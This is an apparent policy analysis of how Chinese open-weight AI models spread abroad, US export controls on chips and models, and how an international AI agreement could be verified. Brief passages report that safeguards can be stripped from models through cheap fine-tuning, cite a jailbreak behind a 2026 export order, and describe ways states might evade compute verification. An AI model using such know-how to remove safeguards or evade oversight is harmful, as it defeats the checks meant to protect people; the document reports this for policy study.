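Huawei has hardly any AI chips to spare for foreign buyers, but anyone with an internet connection can download a Chinese AI model. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A university in Jakarta can download Qwen without reducing the supply for Alibaba's customers in China.

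Running a model still takes hardware, because a computer has to hold all the weights in its memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but the largest models are of little use without advanced chips, and outside China those are nearly always American. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need at least 18 of them, plus some memory for the user's text.

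The copies also last, because neither Moonshot nor Beijing can retrieve weights that a foreign ministry has stored on its own machines.

### App, programming interface or download

People who use DeepSeek's app send every question to the company's servers. A software firm can pay DeepSeek for access through a programming interface and build the model into its own product. The firm also depends on DeepSeek, though it can often switch to a competitor's model without much work. Someone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without DeepSeek's knowledge or pay another company to run it.

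Microsoft has treated DeepSeek's app and its model weights differently. It banned its employees from using DeepSeek in 2025, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). *Microsoft DeepSeek* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company was considering running a DeepSeek model on its own servers to make its office assistant, Copilot Cowork, cheaper to operate. This would let Microsoft use the model without sending its customers' documents to China.

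| Kind of use | What stops if the Chinese company withdraws | What can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's app or website | The service, at once | Web traffic and data from users' computers |
| Its paid programming interface | Products that rely on it, until the developer connects another model | Counts of the text that models process |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing at once, but later versions may not come | Download counts, which miss later copying |

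No single figure therefore describes the spread of Chinese models.

### Where people use DeepSeek

The most detailed estimates by country are the DeepSeek market shares in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The figures below for Iran, Syria and the African countries come from a Republic World article (2026) on the same research.

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share of the AI market |
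|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | about 43% |
| Iran | about 25% |
| Syria | about 23% |
| Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda, Niger | 11–14% |

Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. The African figures are uncertain. The Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, which also draws on Microsoft's research, gives figures of 18 per cent for Ethiopia and 17 per cent for Zimbabwe.

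*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates overall AI use. Windows computers report visits to AI websites unless the user has opted out. Microsoft scales up the result to include people with other computers, then people with phones, assuming that phones account for the same proportion of AI use as of other web traffic. That assumption probably matters a great deal in Africa, where many people have a phone but no computer. According to the paper, Microsoft has limited data from Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, three of the places where DeepSeek's share is highest. Microsoft also pools countries with little data, and its East African group includes Ethiopia and Uganda. If it did the same for DeepSeek's market shares, the figure for Ethiopia partly reflects DeepSeek use in the rest of the group.

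A large share of AI use can also mean few people. Misra and colleagues estimate that less than 13 per cent of working-age people in sub-Saharan Africa used AI in mid-2025. In a country at that level, even the higher estimate of DeepSeek's share would come to only

0.13 × 0.18 ≈ 2.3 per cent

of the working-age population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) updates the figures for overall use but gives none for DeepSeek.

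Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) counted visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services for *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. The Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By August it had fallen back to about 7 per cent. Chinese services took more than 20 per cent in 11 countries and gained most in developing countries and those with close ties to China. The count leaves out phone apps, programming interfaces and downloaded models. Wang and Siler-Evans think it probably understates Chinese use, since people can download many Chinese models but few of the leading American ones.

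### What developers use

Chinese models do far better among developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing open-weight models. By March 2026 it had recorded 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and all other Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, for about 210 million. People also make derivatives by training a published model further. Qwen was the base for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 per cent in January 2024.

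A download is a request for a file and may not represent a new user. Automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a bank that serves a million customers from one downloaded copy adds only one to the count. About three-quarters of the downloads were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates, and describes the public counts as less precise. Lambert and Brand sort models by the country of the company that made them, so their totals don't show where the users live.

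Another source is OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026 and were processing more than four times as much text by July. Much of this demand comes from rich countries. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (ARY News) reports that the United States, Singapore and Germany each accounted for more of the traffic than China did. Cheng names DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens among the companies that have adopted Chinese AI. OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate the shift, because the service makes prices easy to compare and the figures leave out developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

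Researchers have similar preferences. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that among research papers on language models that used a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone made up nearly half.

Chinese models thus seem to have two different groups of foreign users. People in sanctioned or poor countries use DeepSeek's free app, while developers and researchers, many of them in rich countries, build on Qwen and other open-weight models.

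### Why they choose Chinese models

The most likely reason people use DeepSeek in Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria is that they cannot easily use American services. These are the best examples so far of third countries turning to a denied country's technology because the original was hard to get. But the restrictions on American services in these countries have little to do with keeping chips from China, and some may come from the users' own governments. Even with those restrictions, DeepSeek had less than half the market in Russia and Cuba, by Microsoft's estimate.

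Price matters more to developers than to people who chat with a free app. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, so a firm that pays $60,000 a month for an American model might pay $10,000 to $15,000 for a Chinese one. The difference doesn't affect most consumers, because American companies offer free versions too. Microsoft puts more weight on DeepSeek's free service as a reason for its spread, because users need neither a credit card nor a paid upgrade.

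The best Chinese open-weight models, which people can download, overtook the best American ones in quality in late 2024 and were still ahead in early 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. They point out that a small lead can bring many users, because developers tend to pick the best model available. China's censorship rules have not put foreigners off either, according to the title of ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

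Language support probably has more effect on whether people use AI than on which country's AI they choose. Microsoft attributes part of the rapid growth in Asia to better support for local languages. The share of people using AI rose by 43 per cent in South Korea and 36 per cent in Thailand in less than a year. But Microsoft's main examples, from Korea and Japan, concern improvements in OpenAI's models. Chinese models have largely caught up in the number of languages they support, so few countries now need to choose a Chinese or an American supplier because of language.

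ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Huawei's phones can explain little of this popularity, because the company sells few of them abroad. Phones from other Chinese brands are a more plausible explanation, but Microsoft's data come mainly from computers and are poorly suited to testing it. Microsoft also mentions that Huawei and other firms promoted DeepSeek in Africa and worked with telecoms companies there.

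American chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company that is short of chips cannot serve the whole world from its own data centres, but foreigners who download its model supply their own computers. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because Mistral of France and Meta of the United States led the field with open-weight models before the Chinese companies did, and neither was denied chips. The Journal reports that intense competition at home is pushing Chinese AI companies abroad, and that President Xi has championed open-source models for developing countries.

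### National projects in Singapore and the Emirates

A country can use a Chinese model without committing itself much to China. AI Singapore's regional language model, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia chips. If Alibaba went out of business, the current version would keep working, and AI Singapore could base the next one on Google's Gemma, as it has done before. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, which a rich state could afford to pay again.

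Losing access to American chips would be harder for Singapore. It could keep using the machines it has but would struggle to train larger models or serve many more people. Since November 2026, a Singaporean company has generally needed an American licence to import advanced chips. A project that uses a Chinese model is therefore more exposed to decisions by the American government than by the Chinese government.

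The K2-Think model from the United Arab Emirates also combines Qwen with American processors. The Emirati government has accepted limits on cooperation with China, but these may have little effect on such a project because a university can download Qwen without negotiating with Alibaba.

Many other national projects rely on American partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects involved at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners were American.

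### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser report on the American website Lawfare that the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards against hacking. They say this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

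The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds lost access at the same time, some in the middle of a task. On 26 June the department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Anthropic restored foreign access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

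Politicians reacted quickly. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the G7 summit to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced AI. This suggests some allies wanted more dependable access to American models rather than replacements for them.

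The timing of the known cases gives little support to the argument by CEPA, a Washington think tank, that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, with Chinese open-weight models among the alternatives. Singapore had switched to Qwen in 2025, and Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter four months before the order of 12 June 2026. *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026), published eight days before the order, describes American companies moving to DeepSeek because of price. News of Microsoft's interest in DeepSeek came out during the withdrawal, but *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* (Liang, 2026) also attributes that interest to cost.

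No government is yet known to have replaced an American model with a Chinese one because of the withdrawal. The withdrawal may still have influenced plans that are not public, since a ministry can take a year or more to choose a supplier. Its effect will be hard to isolate because Moonshot announced Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable returned, and a better Chinese model would have attracted users anyway.

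### Whether restrictions send users elsewhere

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that limiting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative can make it less safe, because some people will use unauthorised tools and others will turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Anthropic can watch for misuse of its models and close an account, but nobody can do that for a copy of Kimi on a private server. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Gomes adds that closed models can have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service for less than 20 cents.

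He gives indirect evidence that demand moves elsewhere. He cites a smuggling network that handled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people evading rules, but neither involves a country changing its supplier.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when a restriction does more harm than good. In his model, the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after *t* years is

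1 − e^(−λ*t*),

where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. He assumes a rate of 0.95 for well-equipped attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain public software. After one year, about 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders have a substitute. The restriction has then held back the defenders more than the people it was aimed at.

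Those rates are assumptions, and depending on the values Commey chooses, any of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, can come out best. He does not conclude that companies should publish everything. Release is irreversible, and it would help amateur attackers most because they have few other ways to get a powerful model.

Supporters of restrictions can also reply that a Chinese substitute may not be good enough. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside a web browser. The best closed models ran code of their choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. In another, K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models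 succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have had less help from those models.

In July, Chinese model weights could not fully replace what the US government had withheld, at least for hacking. K3 may well have been good enough for drafting letters or writing routine software. If so, restrictions mainly drive away customers whose work posed little danger, while still somewhat hindering the dangerous uses that prompted them. This favours narrow restrictions over an order that cuts off every foreigner.

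Others would change the form of control. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the United States cannot stop advanced AI from spreading but can regulate it better at home. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control, including controls on access to running models, because people will find a way round any single one.

### American and European open-weight models

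A country that fears another withdrawal has alternatives to Chinese models. Mistral's early models made Europe the leader in open-weight models in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and Meta's Llama then took the lead. The European share of new derivatives fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026, and Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent.

Lambert and Brand found that American developers were stronger in large models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super attracted 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for models of that size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target. Much of China's lead in total downloads comes from small Qwen models, which suppliers in other countries could also make. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and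 Dohmen (2026) argue that the United States should compete with China by supporting open models, encouraging permissive licences and adjusting its export controls.

The US government could instead try to make Chinese weights harder to get. After reports in July 2026 that it was considering this, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others published a joint defence of open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, were arguing the opposite. A ban might stop American cloud companies from running Qwen for a customer in Brazil. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights and enough computers to run them.

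### Shared models without shared chips

Belarus and Cuba come closest to belonging to a Chinese sphere in AI models, because many people there use DeepSeek and have limited access to American services. But a person can switch to a better chatbot in an afternoon if one becomes available. Switching would cost more for developers who have adapted Qwen, since they would have to train and test another model. Most of them can run Qwen on American chips, and Alibaba cannot switch off the copies they already have.

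Shared models alone therefore do not amount to a parallel sphere, though they do give Chinese companies influence. If most new derivatives start from Qwen, programmers will write tools for it and learn its quirks, and some will prefer the next Qwen for that reason. This influence depends on Alibaba continuing to publish good models, and it is a weak means of coercion.

Other countries would depend more on Chinese companies if those companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, or published models that ran well only on Huawei's Ascend chips. A ministry in another country that wanted the newest Chinese model would then have to send its data to a Chinese company's servers, or buy chips from Huawei, which is serving its customers in China first.

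## Whether an agreement on AI could bind countries that use two technology stacks

A ministry in Jakarta that runs a Chinese model on American chips has to follow American export conditions, the terms of the model's licence and Indonesian law. None of these is an agreement between the United States and China. As of December 2026, no global treaty limits how anyone may train or use advanced AI, and neither country has accepted a limit that the other can check.

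### The rules that exist

American licence conditions apply in the most places, but Washington wrote them alone. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a foreign ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model. The export controls Beijing proposed in October would regulate what leaves China.

The European Union's AI Act treats the two stacks more alike, because it places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whichever chips trained it. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari adds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent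 technical way to check them.

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but China took no part in negotiating it, and it does not cover national defence. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither of which can order a country to stop a training run.

China proposed its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin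 Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), so there are at least 34 signatories.

WAICO appears to have little power. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists its objectives as wider access to AI technology, international cooperation, and safe, ethical AI. Xinhua describes an independent organisation committed to consultation and shared benefit, and mentions no inspectors, limits on AI training or penalties. Joining therefore seems to commit a government to little, and it may help to attract Chinese training or equipment. Indonesia signed four months before Washington began requiring a licence for every advanced chip Indonesia imports, and the country still depends on those chips.

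### What Trump and Xi agreed

During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two main suppliers set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the American term "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

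Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in November. The United States and China would exchange methods of testing AI models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development.

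Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, and not to launch any major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also develop joint guardrails for AI, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). At the talks, Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

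The military understanding broadens a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers the two countries' own forces, and an outsider would find it very hard to check whether an officer had considered a strike or just clicked to approve it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

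The Shenzhen meeting changed nothing directly for third countries, but it produced some evidence that the United States and China can make promises to each other about AI while the United States is denying China chips. Bessent insisted that the competition would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What someone would have to check

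The two governments might go further and agree to limit the training of the most powerful models, both in their own countries and among their customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how one state could check the compliance of another that has the money and skill to cheat. They think many agreements would be feasible with enough political will, but most of the technical tools still need years of development. Until those tools are ready, on-site inspectors can often take their place.

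| What to check | Who has the information | What changes if the chips are Huawei's |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | The chip maker at first, then the host state and inspectors | Huawei and its Chinese factories would have to disclose their production and sales |
| Who uses them | The cloud operator, or the host state if it runs its own chips | Huawei Cloud or a local company would hold the records |
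| How much computing a training run takes | The operator, with inspectors or a meter on the chip to confirm it | Inspectors would need Ascends and Huawei's software to repeat the work |
| What the model can do | The developer and outside testers | Little if the developer has published the weights |

To locate chips, inspectors could begin by visiting a data centre, counting the machines against the operator's declaration and installing cameras to show whether any are removed. This works equally well for Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, as long as the host state lets the inspectors in.

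Inspectors can't find an undeclared data centre by counting declared chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, because few factories make them and secret data centres may be hard to find. If Huawei's factories stayed outside the scheme, inspectors could count every Ascend chip in a Malaysian data centre and still not know whether another thousand had gone elsewhere.

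A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. At 200,000 kilometres a second, a reply that arrives after 0.01 seconds means that the chip is at most

0.01 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

Someone who extracted the key could send a fake reply from another country. A verifier would also have to trust whoever built the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. American officials would surely be just as suspicious of a Huawei-designed location device. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside existing chips. This processor could in principle come from a maker both sides accept.

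Cloud companies already know a good deal about their customers from billing them. Ansari describes proposals for these companies to verify who owns a customer company, add up its chip-hours and raise a warning as it nears a legal threshold, all without reading its data or code. A customer could still divide its work among several providers. If it used both Huawei Cloud and Amazon, each would see only part of the total, and neither the Chinese nor the US government currently has a way to add the parts together. A ministry that runs its own chips has no outside provider to count its use.

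It is harder to establish how much computing a training run has used. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators in those tests were not trying to hide it. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of its work, and that a sample of the jobs be repeated in a second data centre that both sides trust. Different chip designs round numbers slightly differently, so results from Huawei's Ascend chips would probably have to be checked on other Ascend chips. American inspectors would then have to learn Huawei's systems, and Huawei would have to supply them with machines.

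Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connection is enough to send answers to users but far too slow for the volume of corrections that chips exchange while training a model together. A 128-chip limit would disrupt Huawei's designs considerably, because an operator would have to break up a 384-chip SuperPod. Negotiators might allow larger groups of Ascends because each chip is weaker, but they would then have to agree on how much weaker.

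A meter on the chip would make much of this easier. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, although its counters serve to find faults and an operator can get at them through the chip's built-in software. One design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and a limited allowance of computing. On an H100, with its 80 billion transistors, they would take up at most

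10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the total. The space is trivial, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If both Nvidia and Huawei began in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the meter need not be impossible to tamper with, so long as inspectors can tell that someone has, which is also how nuclear inspectors use seals.

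Of the checks an agreement might require, testing what a model can do depends least on who made the chips. Anyone can test a model whose developer has published the weights, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. If the weights are secret, testers need proof that they are examining the model the developer actually uses. Some Nvidia chips have a protected area that could let approved test code run without exposing the model to the testers or the test to the developer. Huawei would need an equivalent that American testers trusted. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined state, and they warn that the science of testing is immature, so a model could pass a properly run test and still be dangerous.

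### Countries and chips outside the agreement

Most proposals deal with countries outside the agreement by controlling their supply of chips. Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which Ansari summarises, is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would bar countries without certified regulation of advanced AI from importing advanced chips. Ramiah and colleagues propose registers of chips, licences that the hardware checks, and limits at which the hardware stops calculating. A chip taken out of the member countries without a licence would then be of little use.

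These measures work only on chips from participating manufacturers. If China had not joined, a country that refused inspection could buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei would gain customers excluded under the agreement. Even if China joined later, the Ascends that Huawei had already made would have no licence lock.

Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. They suggest that international cooperation might be unnecessary for a time if American controls and security were strong enough to keep advanced AI in the United States, but that seems unrealistic now that Chinese companies are training models close to the frontier. The controls have also given Huawei a protected market at home, which could help it become the outside supplier that would undermine an agreement.

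Small data centres would also make an agreement harder to enforce. Without an agreement, companies train their largest models in a few enormous buildings. A cheating state would have reason to split the work among several smaller ones, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch sites with about 5,000 chips. Huawei's known foreign offers are smaller, at 2,000 to 3,000 chips each, but two or three customers could reach that number by cooperating.

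### A training run on 10,000 Ascends

In a hypothetical case, a state outside any agreement trains a model on 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for 90 days. No foreign customer is known to have close to that many.

Published figures for the 910C range from about 750 to 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 780 trillion is a fair value. A chip never works at full speed throughout training, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Huawei's engineers have reported using about 30 per cent of the available speed for one very large model on some 6,000 Ascends, and over 50 per cent for a model of simpler design on 8,192. A rate of 35 per cent is plausible for a skilled team. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the total is

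10,000 × (7.8 × 10^14) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

The result is 1.7 × 10^25 with the lower speed and 30 per cent utilisation, and 3.1 × 10^25 with the higher speed and 50 per cent. A less experienced team could do worse, and a run this long would have some breakdowns, but the total still exceeds 10^25 as long as average utilisation, including stoppages, stays above about 16.5 per cent.

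The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about the same amount of computing to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That much computing would now produce a much stronger model because methods have improved, though the leading companies use far more.

At 35 per cent utilisation, the state would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about six weeks. It would need 14 months to reach 10^26, the threshold at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California used the same figure later that year in SB 53, its law on advanced AI. According to Ansari, the American order also covered cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The 10,000 Ascends have a peak speed of 7.8 × 10^18, less than a twelfth of that, so the cluster would have been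 too small to report.

None of these laws would automatically apply to the imaginary state. It would have to notify the European Commission and meet the EU's safety duties if it offered the model in Europe, but not if it kept the model for its own ministries or army.

Huawei would know roughly how many chips it had sold and where it had installed them. If its engineers stayed to maintain the system, they would probably learn what it was for. The Chinese government could ask Huawei for this information, and its draft export controls might require the company to register some of the technology beforehand. The host state would know everything because the project is its own.

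Outsiders would have to rely on indirect evidence. Huawei's 384-chip system reportedly draws about 560 kilowatts, so 26 of them would need nearly 15 megawatts before cooling. They would use about 350,000 kilowatt-hours a day, almost a hundred times the average daily use in training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. A foreign government could look for the building's heat with infrared cameras, or notice new substations and large shipments. It could not easily tell from the heat whether the machines were training a language model or forecasting the weather. An employee who talked to a foreign government might reveal more than any satellite, and Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

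The United States could object that using Ascend chips may break its export laws. It could threaten the companies that financed or installed them, but it has no right to enter the building. China could withhold repairs and later chips, although it has no published rule against large training runs abroad and may see no reason to intervene. If the state had joined WAICO, the other members could presumably raise the matter there. Nobody outside the state could demand to see the training records.

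If the state had rented the same chips from Huawei Cloud instead, Huawei would know how many were running and for how long, and could switch them off. The state could still stay under a computing threshold by adapting Qwen or another published model for a dangerous purpose, which might take only a small fraction of 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

### Whether a second stack puts its users beyond reach

The example supports the view that a second stack lets the countries using it escape an agreement. The state in the example needs nothing from Nvidia to finish its training run, and an agreement that relied on features in American chips would not constrain it. As in the model of Clayton and colleagues, a state with a good alternative has less reason to obey.

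Few countries could avoid an agreement on AI by buying Chinese chips in 2026. Huawei has not completed any known foreign sale of its Ascend chips, and most governments that considered them also want American chips. Washington can still influence Malaysia or Egypt when they use Chinese machines, because it can make their next Nvidia order harder. It has much less influence over Iran, which is already under heavy American sanctions. For a state in that position, a Chinese supplier could determine whether it has a large AI cluster or none.

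Users who rent from Huawei Cloud also remain within Beijing's reach, and an agreement that China joined could make use of that.

The best evidence that some users are beyond anyone's control comes from downloaded models such as Kimi. People who download OpenAI's open-weight models are also beyond control, so publishing a model's weights prevents anyone from controlling the people who download it, whichever country it comes from.

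### Whether two suppliers could bind all their customers

The United States and China could set the same conditions for every buyer. An American licence for Nvidia chips and a Chinese licence for Huawei's Ascend chips might both require the host country to admit the same inspectors. A country could not then avoid inspection by turning to the other supplier.

The reactors at Loviisa are the main precedent, because Finland accepted common inspections of Soviet equipment and the main nuclear exporters later adopted shared conditions. Chips are more promising in one respect, because very few companies make the advanced ones. China's draft controls would also let Beijing attach such a condition to licences, much as Washington already attaches conditions to its own.

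Suppliers would have less leverage over their customers than in nuclear power, because a data centre, unlike a reactor, needs no regular deliveries of fuel. A buyer that broke its promise would mainly lose repairs and the next generation of chips. That loss would be serious, because chips age quickly, but not immediate. Suppliers could not take back model weights they had already published. Other producers, such as Mistral in France, would also have to join, or buyers would turn to them instead.

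Each supplier would also be tempted to relax the terms to win a sale, as the Soviet Union did with India in 1988. The United States and China are competing for AI customers, and American officials regard Chinese AI as part of the danger. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using was for American companies to keep their lead. Washington and Beijing may come to fear terrorists or criminals with powerful AI, as Washington and Moscow feared the spread of the bomb. The incident channel is a small sign of this, but the United States and China have not agreed on any condition for their customers.

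Countries that buy AI from the United States or China might also object. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let a few states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. Brazil would have the same complaint if the United States and China set a limit for it and exempted their own companies.

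### Whether host states could be bound directly

An agreement could instead place the duty on the country where the computers are. That country controls the land, customs and the electricity supply, and its courts can order an operator to open its records. Its inspectors could count Huawei's Ascend chips as easily as Nvidia's H100s. The limit could apply to computing power of any origin, so that switching suppliers would not change the country's obligations.

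Finland's example supports this approach at least as much as it supports agreement between suppliers, because Finland had itself accepted inspection of all its nuclear material under the treaty. The EU's AI Act adds some newer support. It shows that a law can set duties for developers regardless of who made their chips, though it covers access to a market and gives nobody the right to search a foreign data centre. The data-centre law that Malaysia is considering and Singapore's offer to help with American checks are possible starting points. Extending such checks to Ascend chips would be a modest technical step but more difficult diplomatically.

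But every host state would have to agree, and the signatories of WAICO have so far accepted much less than this. A government that wants to train a military model in secret has the least reason to sign. A government that signs may lack the engineers to check a large cluster, or may choose not to scrutinize a foreign client who pays well. In the example, an honest host could tell inspectors about the 10,000 Ascend chips, but the inspectors would still want Huawei's sales records to be sure there were no others.

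An agreement would therefore probably bind host states best if the suppliers supported it. Many countries accepted nuclear inspection partly because it gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. Malaysia or Brazil might accept inspectors in return for dependable supplies of chips from both the United States and China, but neither supplier currently offers such a deal.
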